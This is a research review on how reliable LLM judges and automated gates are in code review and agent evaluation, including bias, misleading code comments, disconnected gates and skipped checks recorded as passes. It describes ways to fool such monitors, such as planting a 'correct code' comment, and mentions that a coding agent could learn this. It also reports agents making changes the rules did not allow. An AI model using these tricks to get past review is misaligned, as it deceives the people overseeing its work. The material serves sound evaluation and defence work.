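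Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They warn that they tried only one rubric.

The choice of measure may also matter. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless filler to answers and found a length bias of about 0.13 in MiniMax's models and 0.55 in the smallest Qwen3 model. One of the models they tested, MiniMax M2.7, had the lowest correlation in the larger study (0.0004). A judge may show no general preference for long answers and still react to filler, so it seems too early to drop length tests.

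Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa alongside raw agreement.
2. Measure position bias by swapping the answers.
3. Repeat every evaluation at least three times.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

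This is a sensible minimum for judges that compare answers. A judge that reviews one pull request at a time can't be tested by swapping the order of answers, so it needs other tests.

### Small edits to a single response

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, built to test judges that grade one response at a time. The software takes responses with known scores, has a language model edit them, and checks whether the judge still gives the right score. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on three sets of responses. One contains school essays graded from 1 to 6. The other two, HarmBench and FORTRESS, contain chatbot responses to harmful requests, and the judges mostly graded these responses yes or no.

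The table shows how often the four judges gave the expected score, on average. The expected score stays the same for every edit except the last two.

| Edit | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Blank lines added or removed | 35% | 62% | 73% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 53% | 55% | 83% |
| Indented lines | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
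| Longer version, same content | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter version, same content | 48% | | 73% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | | 63% | 50% |
| New essays written to fit each grade | 68% | | |

The table gives only weak support for Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting changes disturb judges more than paraphrasing does. A low score can come from the judge's ordinary mistakes as well as from the edit. On the essays, the judges matched the expected grade for only 38% of exact copies, and for 35% after a change in blank lines. Formatting changes do seem to have lowered scores on HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing lowered them more than any formatting change did. Most tests also used only ten responses, so a single response can move a judge's score by ten points.

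The results for rewrites that reverse the correct verdict are more worrying. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time. For code, the equivalent would be planting a bug in a correct patch and finding that the judge still approves it half the time.

The software can also edit records of AI agents at work. One model plans the changes, and another rewrites the agent's messages so that the agent breaks a rule or stops breaking one. People had to fix 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records by hand, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations (31%), while the other three judges missed 2 each. On 16 records edited to follow the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 and the others flagged 1 each. Opus and Gemini both scored 81% overall, although Opus mostly missed violations and Gemini mostly raised false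 alarms. These samples are too small to rank the judges, but they show that judges with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors.

### Replacing the judge or adding more judges

Teams replace their judges when new models come out, which can change scores even if the work being judged stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on three sets of paired answers. Of the 18 comparisons between one model and the next, only two showed a statistically reliable gain, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the second smallest. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points. GLM-5.1 was the best judge on one set, MiniMax M2.7 on another and mimo-v2-pro on the third.

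If a team's defect rate falls after its judge changes, the team can't tell whether its code has improved or the new judge is more lenient. The simplest precaution is to run both judges on the same code changes for a while. A team that uses a hosted model may not know when to do this, because providers sometimes update their models without notice, as Norman and colleagues point out.

Another option is to poll several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if they always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured this dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. On a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs, repeated votes from one Qwen3 model had a ρ of 0.94 to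 0.97. For MiniMax models, it was 0.66 to 0.71.

Their model of a jury gives each item its own probability q that the judge gets it right:

q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0, and almost every q is near 0 or 1. The judge is then nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given item, so asking again changes little. This model's predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by less than one point, compared with 8 to 9 points for predictions that assumed independent votes.

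Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have. Similarly, pooling six judges in AgentJudgeBench did no better than using the best one, and in the RAND test on agent records, the best trio of judges only matched the best single judge.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate each other, which changed accuracy by up to 32 points. The large gains came from pairing a weak judge with a strong one. Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% after debating GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. The software counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for the first option and didn't record how often this happened, so some of the change may not be due to the debate.

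### Notes attached to identical code

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked for these problems in judges of code. They took the pairs of correct and incorrect answers from CodeJudgeBench and, without changing the code, added a short note about each answer to the prompt. For example, one note called the first answer a refined revision and the second the original draft. They tested eleven kinds of note, with answer order as a twelfth cue. The note meant to attract the judge was always attached to the first answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

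The next table shows how often two small open models chose the first program when asked which of two programs correctly solved a problem. The rates are calculated from the models' accuracy in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first program 50% of the time.

| Note about the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 58% | 46% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92% | 55% |
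| Refined for clarity and correctness | 85% | 56% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 50% |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 52% |
| Written by a well-known model, AlphaCode2 | 64% | 47% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 59% | 47% |
| Preferred by 90% of developers | 56% | 43% |
| Rich formatting and trivia | 52% | 42% |
| Focuses on the final answer | 46% | 47% |
| Comes from a minority group | 45% | 43% |
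| Extended, highly detailed | 29% | 39% |

A remark about tone made Qwen2.5-Coder choose the first program 92% of the time. Calling a program long and detailed pushed both judges toward the other program, the opposite of what length bias would predict. Some of the notes are relevant, however, since a claim that someone has revised a program for correctness would be reasonable evidence if it were true.

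Qwen3-4B shows why average accuracy can miss this kind of bias. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 71% with no note and 72% with the note about tone. But the note raised its accuracy by 9 points when the first program was correct and lowered it by 9 points when the second was correct. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 53% without a note, barely better than guessing, so it had little besides the notes to base its choices on.

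The notes also made Qwen2.5-Coder look more dependable. When Zhao and colleagues asked it the same question twice, it gave the same verdict 59% of the time without a note and 86% of the time with the note about tone. As with Qwen3 8B's position bias, its verdicts became more consistent because it relied on something other than the code.

The paper also reports that the note about formatting and trivia cut the accuracy of an OpenAI model, which it calls only "GPT", from 77% to 61% on one task. However, the GPT results should not count as evidence until someone explains or repeats them. For all 33 combinations of note and task, GPT's reported accuracy equals Qwen3-4B's plus a fixed amount for each task: 12.48 points for writing programs, 8.50 for repairing them and 19.03 for writing tests. Separate measurements of two models would not keep the same gap to a hundredth of a point. The study's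 evidence therefore comes from two small models, one of which, Qwen3-4B, gave a usable verdict on only 44% of items.

The proposed controls are still reasonable, and most are cheap:

- Show each pair in both orders, format the answers alike and keep the prompt neutral.
- Try several wordings of the prompt and run each more than once.
- Report how often the judge fails to give a usable verdict.
- When a verdict changes under any of these checks, compile the code, run tests or ask a person.
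- Have that person decide before seeing the judge's verdict, so that it does not sway them.

### Comments and names inside the code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, an earlier study, is closer to code review because its judges saw one program at a time. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took correct and incorrect solutions to 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages and changed each program in six ways that did not affect what it did. The table shows the false rejection and false acceptance rates for Python.

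| Change to the program | GPT-4o: correct code rejected | GPT-4o: wrong code accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct code rejected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 37% | 36% | 19% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 8% | 49% | 17% | 35% |
| Comment: written by an expert | 15% | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| Comment: written by a beginner | 20% | 29% | 47% | 13% |
| Comments describing a different task | 40% | 18% | 51% | 15% |
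| Random 24-letter variable names | 13% | 45% | 27% | 31% |
| One unused function added | 22% | 33% | 39% | 20% |

Most of these changes made the judge more lenient or more strict but had much less effect on its ability to tell correct code from wrong code. Adding the comment "correct code" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on this balanced set by only about two points, from 74% to 72%. If the judge were used to decide which code to accept, the effect would be serious, because the share of wrong code accepted would rise from 37% to 49%. Anyone who writes code can add such a comment, including a coding agent that has learned what gets its code approved.

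Moon and colleagues examined two of the changes more closely with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Random variable names as short as two letters made the model more lenient, and longer names strengthened the effect. Adding eight unused functions raised the share of wrong programs it accepted from 37% to 53%. Asking it to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the average shift on wrong code from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but also lowered overall accuracy on unmodified code from 72% to 67%.

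All of these judges are now old, and stronger models may well ignore a comment that says "correct code". A team can still use the study as a template by making the same six changes to its own code and testing its current judge. Descriptions of a code change can mislead reviewers in a similar way.

### Stable judges that miss defects

The main objection to this approach is that a consistent and unbiased judge can still be bad at finding bugs. For example, a judge that approved every pull request would give the same verdict every time, and misleading comments would never change it.

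Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found a less extreme case. They gave two Qwen models 102 pairs of identical answers, for which the right verdict was a tie, and 102 pairs in which one answer was better. Neither model ever preferred one of two identical answers. With a neutral prompt, they picked the better answer in 82% and 87% of the other pairs. With a stricter prompt, this fell to 59% and 79%, below the researchers' threshold for a useful judge. Ties counted as misses, and in a smaller preliminary test, a strict prompt had led one of the models to declare ties in pairs where it had previously picked the better answer. A judge can thus avoid false preferences by declaring ties too often to be useful.

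Supporters of consistency testing accept that it isn't enough on its own. Norman and colleagues call repeatability necessary but insufficient, and Usami and colleagues set separate pass marks for false preferences and for finding the better answer. A judge that passes both can still do poorly on one type of question. On a larger set of 485 questions, another judge met both marks overall but, with the strict prompt, found the better answer in only 58 of 154 questions about following precise instructions.

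Judges with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, even though the two are closely related. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges, so a skeptic could argue that accuracy already captures most of what consistency tests measure. But in tests by Norman and colleagues, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 both scored about 80% on JudgeBench, while GLM-5 changed its verdict on 23% of pairs when the order changed and GPT-5.4 on 11%.

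The best reply to both objections is that inconsistency proves error. If a pair has one right answer and the judge's verdict changes with the order, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong, so its error rate over both orders is at least half its flip rate. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38% of JudgeBench pairs, so at least 19% of its verdicts were wrong. Similarly, a judge that accepts a function and then rejects it because of a new comment was wrong one of the two times. A judge can pass these tests and still have a high error rate, so it must also be tested on known bugs. But the tests can reveal errors without reference labels, so a team can run them on its own pull requests.

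## The case for measuring a judge inside the workflow where it runs

A judge can be accurate, consistent and unbiased and still stop no bugs, for example if its verdict isn't set up to block a merge. Benchmarks and consistency tests can't reveal this because they examine the judge on its own. People who favor measuring in the workflow want to validate the whole screen: the work that arrives, the judge, its threshold, the record of its verdict and the action that follows. This goes further than *Dear Algo*, which doesn't extend validation past the threshold.

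### What a benchmark holds fixed

| Part of the screen | Static benchmark | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming work | Same items every time, with a known share of wrong ones | Changes with users, projects and coding agents |
| Judge | One named version | Provider may update it without notice |
| Input | Every item reaches the judge in full | Context may be missing, or the judge may not run |
| Threshold | Set once by the researchers, or not needed | Set by the team, and may suit some work better than other work |
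| Record | Every verdict kept | Often only "pass" or "fail" |
| Action | None | Block, comment, request a retry, or nothing |
| Labels | For every item | For few items, often late |

Developers also react to a judge's comments, which a stored pull request can't capture.

New kinds of incoming work alone can make a judge unreliable. According to *PromptOps* (2026), a judge that matches human raters on a fixed benchmark may stop matching them after deployment, even if the judge doesn't change. Precision also depends on the share of defective items. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), one detector's precision averaged 96% on two sets where most items were positive, but was 18% on a set where about a tenth were.

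The rule that turns a judge's scores into decisions can matter as much as the scores. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) used a small model to score candidate answers to questions, then compared the results with a simple majority vote among the candidates. Under one rule, using these scores lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. Under another, which let the judge overturn the majority only when the source documents supported the new answer, the same scores raised accuracy by 6.7 points. A benchmark would have given the judge the same score in both cases. The test seems to have used only 30 questions, so these are differences of three and two answers.

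### An ordering agent with a disconnected gate

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) provides the most detailed example. It describes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Customers chat with the agent in English or Mandarin. It fills a cart and should place the order only after the customer confirms. An LLM judge graded each test conversation pass or fail on three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalization. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate gave each conversation an overall pass or fail.

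The researchers compared these automatic results with a full human review of the transcripts. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring patterns of problems, of which the automatic system had captured two (22%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 55%). In a second batch, of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had flagged. The paper attributes the two captured patterns to the gate, but the first batch's conversations are numbered within the range of the second, where the gate flagged nothing. The two patterns probably came from a separate log of the judge's low scores.

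The gate could not act on quality problems because it never received the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In another set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote bug notes on 125, but the gate passed all 220. In an older set of 381, the gate failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had not responded.

The judge also had no suitable category for many of the problems it found. A keyword search classified 114 of the 125 notes as about order confirmation or cart contents. The judge filed 113 of these under "brand voice" because none of its three criteria covered such problems. In one test scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should first check the cart for dairy, but the judge recorded the problem under brand voice, where a low mark would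 not alert anyone to an allergy. Reviewers confirmed 30 patterns across all batches, and 15 of them belonged to categories that the judge's form lacked.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting the judge fail a conversation on them. They expect this to be the easiest fix, since the judge's notes already mention many of the problems. That may be too optimistic, because nobody measured how many of the notes were right. When two people independently labeled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they flagged 16, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations in its set. If the two sets are comparable, neither person would have found a defect in about two-thirds of the conversations with notes. Connecting the notes directly to the gate could therefore block many good orders.

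The percentages are also weak evidence about other agents. The counts are small, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. A test driver, a program that plays the customer, generated the conversations. It was designed to include many difficult situations, such as complicated diets and cancellations, so the gate would probably miss a smaller share of the problems that real customers run into. The finding that the gate was disconnected is much firmer, since it comes from the system's code and logs.

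### Estimating the true defect rate from a judge's flags

If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can use the share of flagged items to estimate how many items are really defective. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Flags come from two sources, defective items that the judge catches and correct items that it rejects by mistake:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false rejection rate × (1 − prevalence)

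Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false rejection rate) ÷ (recall − false rejection rate)

The denominator is the judge's separation, J. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with a recall of 55% and a false rejection rate of 5%, flags 150 of 1,000 changes. The estimate is (0.15 − 0.05) ÷ (0.55 − 0.05) = 20%, or 200 buggy changes. The judge would catch 110 of those 200 and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 correct changes, which gives the 150 flags.

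Zhang and colleagues use the formula to show how badly a weak gate can undercount defects. If a gate catches 18 to 22% of defects, flags 10% of conversations, and has a false rejection rate of at most 5%, the true defect rate is between 29 and 56%. This range is only illustrative, because they assumed the false rejection rate instead of measuring it, and their recall figure counts patterns, while the formula needs the share of defective conversations that the gate flags.

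The correction fails when a gate flags nothing. For the example judge, it gives (0 − 0.05) ÷ 0.50 = −10%, which is impossible. With a false rejection rate of zero, it gives a prevalence of zero for any recall above zero. The ordering agent's gate could not respond to quality problems, so its recall and false rejection rate for them were both zero, which makes the formula 0 ÷ 0.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that raises no flags provides no information about the true defect rate. That is right if the gate's recall is zero or unknown, as it was here. But if a gate is known to catch half of all bugs, a long run without flags is good evidence that bugs are rare. If a judge normally rejects 5% of correct changes, a run of 1,000 changes without a flag almost certainly means it has stopped working.

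A low flagged share or a small number of labels can cause similar problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a classifier with a false alarm rate of 3.2%, and had to set the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share was lower than that. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from only three labeled items, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

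The correction also assumes that error rates measured on one set of items apply to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with biology questions answered by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. A team that measured its judge's error rates on code from one coding agent could make the same mistake by reusing them after switching to another.

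A more robust method is prediction-powered inference, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare with the Rogan–Gladen correction. People label a random sample of the items that the judge is currently reviewing, and the team uses the sample to correct the judge's overall figure:

prevalence = flagged share of all items + (defective share of sample − flagged share of sample)

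Suppose the judge flags 10% of all changes. In the sample, it flags 9% and people find that 13% are buggy. The estimate is 10 + (13 − 9) = 14%. If the judge flags nothing, the estimate is the share that people found. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that with large samples the method's estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen's. The method needs a steady supply of human labels from the workflow itself.

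### Skipped checks recorded as passes

A gate can also fail because its checks do not run. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined a deployed AI agent that builds interactive programs on request. A judge scores each build by looking at the result, and other automatic checks inspect the source code or probe the build in a browser. The company was considering which checks were good enough to block a release, so Xu tested whether 13 of them fired more often on broken builds than on acceptable ones.

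The table shows some of the results, based on 550 builds for the browser checks and 350 for the source checks.

| Check | Fired on broken builds | Fired on acceptable builds | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script error | 27% | 5% | 0.22 |
| Engine metadata | 33% | 16% | 0.17 |
| Version pinning | 17% | 9% | 0.08 |
| Interaction test | 21% | 23% | −0.02 |
| Editable schema | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Blank frame | 0% | 0% | 0 |

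Only the first two checks clearly separated broken from acceptable builds. With 13 checks tested at once, one or two may look useful by luck, and version pinning no longer stood out after Xu corrected for this. Three checks fired on nearly every build, and three never fired. If a tenth of builds were broken, even the best check would raise more false alarms than true ones.

When the software considered a build unsafe to probe, it skipped most of the browser checks and recorded each skipped check as a pass. Over four test runs, this happened to 144 of 895 broken builds (16.1%) and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. Some builds may appear in more than one run, but the rate for broken builds was between 15.6% and 16.6% in each.

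These skips limit what any such check can achieve. Let *s* be the share of broken builds on which it does not run. Since it can only catch a build when it runs:

recorded recall = (1 − *s*) × recall when it runs

The check's recall when it runs can be at most 1, so recorded recall can be at most 1 − *s*, or 1 − 0.161 = 84%. Even a perfect check would therefore miss about one broken build in six. A benchmark where every build loads would not reveal this limit.

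The limit applies to each check, but not necessarily to the whole suite. In the run behind the table, the software skipped 39 broken builds and 1 acceptable one. A narrower version of the script error check, which counts only errors the program doesn't handle, also flagged 39 broken builds and 1 acceptable one. These are probably the same builds, in which case the script error check already flagged what the other checks skipped. Either way, a skip was strong evidence that a build was broken, but the software recorded it as evidence that the build was acceptable.

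GitHub has a similar rule for code. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not prevent a merge, even if the check is required. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that a job that depends on a failed job is also skipped and may not block the merge. Suppose a team sets up an LLM review to start after the build succeeds, and requires only the review. If the build fails, the review never starts, and the team may still be able to merge the change. The team can prevent this by setting the review to run even if the build fails, or by requiring the build too. Even when a review runs, its verdict may not affect the merge. Copilot's reviews now state whether a pull request looks ready to approve, but by default GitHub does not count that assessment toward the merge requirements.

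Xu also found that the blank-frame detector ran but flagged none of the 90 screenshots that people had labeled as showing blank builds. The detector checks for nearly identical colors at a few points on the screen. Changing its threshold would not have helped much, because the related measure of average brightness barely distinguished blank builds from good ones (an AUC of 0.59). The judge also listed no issue in 32.5% of its rejections, which leaves a developer without a specific problem to fix.

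The study's main weakness is its labels. Xu counted a build as broken if the judge rejected it or a user complained, and as acceptable if it passed the judge, was published and drew no complaint. The labels therefore depend partly on the judge's own verdicts. A check that makes the same mistakes as the judge will look better than it is, and one that catches bugs the judge misses may appear to raise false alarms. For the same reason, the study can't measure the judge's accuracy. The result for blank builds avoids this problem because people labeled the screenshots.

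### One judge on twelve sets of documents

Xu recommends recording "did not run" separately from "passed", as a release gate called AGO does. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Italian IT consulting firm uses the gate to decide whether a client should release a new version of a system that answers questions from company documents. The gate's four outcomes are promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. Missing evidence or an unreadable score from the judge never counts as a pass.

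AGO also requires a new test of the judge for each client. The judge has to do well on labeled cases from the client's field before its scores can block a release. The test should preferably have 100 or more cases, with at least 30% in the smaller class, and two people label each case. Until the judge passes, a low score can only send a case to manual review. If the model or prompt changes, the judge has to pass the test again.

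Client data is confidential, so Zeloni and colleagues tested this policy on RAGBench, a public benchmark of 12 datasets. The judge, GPT-4o, had to decide whether the documents supported each answer. Its AUC was 0.78 overall but ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on questions written by experts. With only 100 items per dataset, chance alone could produce a range of roughly 0.15 even if the judge were equally accurate on all 12 datasets. The true differences are therefore probably smaller than the measured ones, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. RAGBench's labels also come from language models, although its makers calibrated them against human labels.

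The threshold added to the variation. Zeloni and colleagues accepted an answer if the judge scored it at least 0.8, and used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how well the resulting verdicts matched the labels (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). GPT-4o had similar AUCs on DelucionQA (0.80) and TAT-QA (0.83), but the correlations were 0.17 on DelucionQA and 0.56 on TAT-QA. The judge ranked answers about equally well on both, so a different threshold would probably have helped on DelucionQA. Across all 12 datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.62.

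A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1-nano, had an AUC of only 0.60, although every response was correctly formatted and came with a plausible explanation. A team that only read its output would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

These results support testing a judge on each new kind of work, but they come from a static benchmark. Someone who prefers fixed benchmarks could reasonably respond by reporting scores by subject. That would help a team whose work resembles one of the subjects, but it would help little with a private codebase that has its own conventions, or with finding out whether the gate works as intended.

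Local testing also has a practical limit, because a few dozen cases are often too few to detect a small decline. Zeloni and colleagues simulated new versions whose pass rate was five points lower than the old version's. With 50 cases, a simple rule that allowed a drop of up to three points promoted 38% of these worse versions, and AGO's stricter setting promoted 35%. With 200 cases, the figures fell to 29% and 22%, but the stricter setting also blocked or sent to review 24% of unchanged versions. The simulation assumed correct labels for every case, so a real gate that relies on a judge would probably do worse.

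### Checking the judge again after launch

A judge that passes a local test may not stay reliable. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check in which at least three people label a fresh sample of the judge's work. The team compares the judge and each person with the majority label, and the judge's score must be no more than two standard deviations below the people's average. The judge met this standard every week during a large trial.

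This standard adjusts for difficult weeks, since people also disagree more when cases are hard. But it becomes lenient when the raters differ widely, and with three raters the standard deviation is a rough estimate. Adding a fixed minimum would be safer.

A drop in agreement doesn't show whether the judge or the work has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly running the judge on a fixed set of items whose human labels never change. If its scores on these items shift, the judge must have changed. If they stay the same while scores on new work fall, the work has changed. The fixed set is in effect a small static benchmark made from the team's own material, so fixed benchmarks and workflow checks work well together.

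### Whether findings from one deployment apply elsewhere

Critics can object that studies of a single deployment prove very little. Nobody else can rerun them on the same data, several things change at once, and the company often chooses what to publish. The ordering agent had one judge, one set of criteria and one brand. Xu's builds came from one short period at one company.

The percentages don't apply to other workflows. At MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 LLM judges on its AI products, the main problem was too many false alarms, the opposite of the ordering agent's problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that real failures had become so rare that a false alarm rate of 1% was enough to overwhelm human reviewers. The team made its judges less strict and kept a set of severe failures to check that the judges still caught the worst cases. Escalating more of the judges'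 notes, as Zhang and colleagues advise, would have made the problem worse.

Supporters can reply that a team mainly needs the error rates of its own gate, and that other companies' studies can show it what to look for. Some of the failures do recur elsewhere. GitHub's rule for skipped jobs applies to any project that uses it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied unnoticed failures in another deployed agent. The largest group, with eight incidents, consisted of steps that never happened and faults in the monitoring.

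*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also provides support from a controlled setting, tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests. People identified 11 cases in which the agent made a change that the rules did not allow at that point. LLM judges reading the conversation passed 10 or 11 of them, and a judge using the strongest model passed 6. A simple program that checked the agent's recorded actions caught all 11. The strongest judge also caught all 11 when it received the rules, but it failed most of the cases that the agent had handled correctly. The sample is small, but it suggests that the ordering agent's judge was not unusual in missing problems with the timing of an action.

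Teams can also add a control group to their own measurements. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in records of agents at work and kept the originals for comparison. One judge was given only the agent's final reply, which 200 of the faults had not changed, so its prompt was identical with and without the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these records, depending on the type of fault. Recall alone would have suggested that it was detecting faults, but it would have flagged the originals just as often. A second judge, which was given every step, flagged all 200 faulty records and none of 100 clean ones. A software team could run the same test by planting bugs in copies of merged pull requests and sending both versions through its normal review process.

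Without such a control, the results of even a very large deployment are hard to interpret. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000. RADAR first excludes certain kinds of code, then uses a separate model to predict the risk of each change. An LLM reviews the changes that remain and can accept one only if it is at least 8 out of 10 confident and finds nothing risky. Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the production incident rate for RADAR-reviewed changes was one-fiftieth the rate for others.

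These results measure the whole screen by what happened afterward, as this approach requires. They are reassuring about the system as Meta uses it. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, and those changes would have had fewer incidents under human review too. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. The figures therefore don't show how much the LLM reviewer contributes beyond the risk model and the other filters. Meta could find out by having the LLM reviewer assess a random sample of eligible changes without acting on its verdicts, sending every sampled change to human reviewers, and comparing the defects that each finds.

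## The case for evidence from outside the judge

Measurements from a workflow can show how often a judge is wrong, but not what information it bases its verdicts on. A judge that sees only a task and an answer must work out for itself whether the answer is right. Some researchers conclude that such a judge can grade only as well as it can solve the task. On this view, a team should give the judge outside information, such as a correct solution, a detailed rubric or the results of running the code.

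### Grading by solving the task again

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a formula in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. They make three assumptions about a judge that has no reference answer:

1. The judge works out its own answer, uninfluenced by the one it is grading. Its answer is correct with probability c, the judge's competence.
2. If the judge's answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers, where k is the number of possible answers.
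3. The judge accepts the answer it is grading if it matches its own, and otherwise rejects it.

The judge therefore accepts a correct answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is also wrong (probability 1 − c) and happens to be the same wrong answer (probability 1/(k − 1)). The false acceptance rate is the product of the two, (1 − c)/(k − 1). Putting both rates into the earlier AUC formula for pass-or-fail judges gives:

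AUC = ½ (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

On a question with four options, a judge that guesses has a competence of 0.25. It accepts 25% of correct answers and 0.75 ÷ 3 = 25% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.5. A judge with a competence of 0.7 accepts 70% of correct answers and 0.3 ÷ 3 = 10% of wrong ones, and its AUC is ½ (1 + 0.7 − 0.1) = 0.8.

The AUC is above 0.5 only if c is greater than 1/k, the score for random guessing. When answers are free text, two wrong answers rarely match, and the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2. The judge with a competence of 0.7 would then have an AUC of 0.85.

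### Mistakes that the judge shares with the author

If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the answer's author, it will accept more wrong answers than the formula predicts. Let m be the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong answer it is grading. The AUC is then ½ (1 + c − m). If m is as large as c, the judge does no better than chance, so a competence above 1/k is necessary but not sufficient for beating chance.

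Language models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For the judge with a competence of 0.7, that would raise m from 0.1 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and lower the AUC from 0.80 to 0.76. The real loss may be larger, because this calculation assumes the judge is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the author got wrong.

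Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models and found that judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model being judged. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from a judge of a different family. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. The correlation persisted when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier models.

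Contrary to the first assumption, the answer being graded can also mislead the judge. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve math questions before grading the answers in front of it, in many cases it repeated the mistakes in those answers. They then had GPT-4 solve each question without seeing any answers and gave it that solution as a reference, which greatly reduced its errors in the math test described earlier. GPT-4 could already solve most of these questions, so solving them without seeing the wrong answers helped it more than outside information would have.

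### Easy questions can flatter a judge

A judge can also raise its AUC by guessing how hard each question is. Suppose an agent gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A judge scores every answer to an easy question high and every answer to a hard question low, without reading the answers. A random correct answer comes from an easy question 90% of the time, and a random wrong answer comes from a hard question 90% of the time. The correct answer scores higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, and the two tie in another 18%. Ties count as half, so the judge's AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

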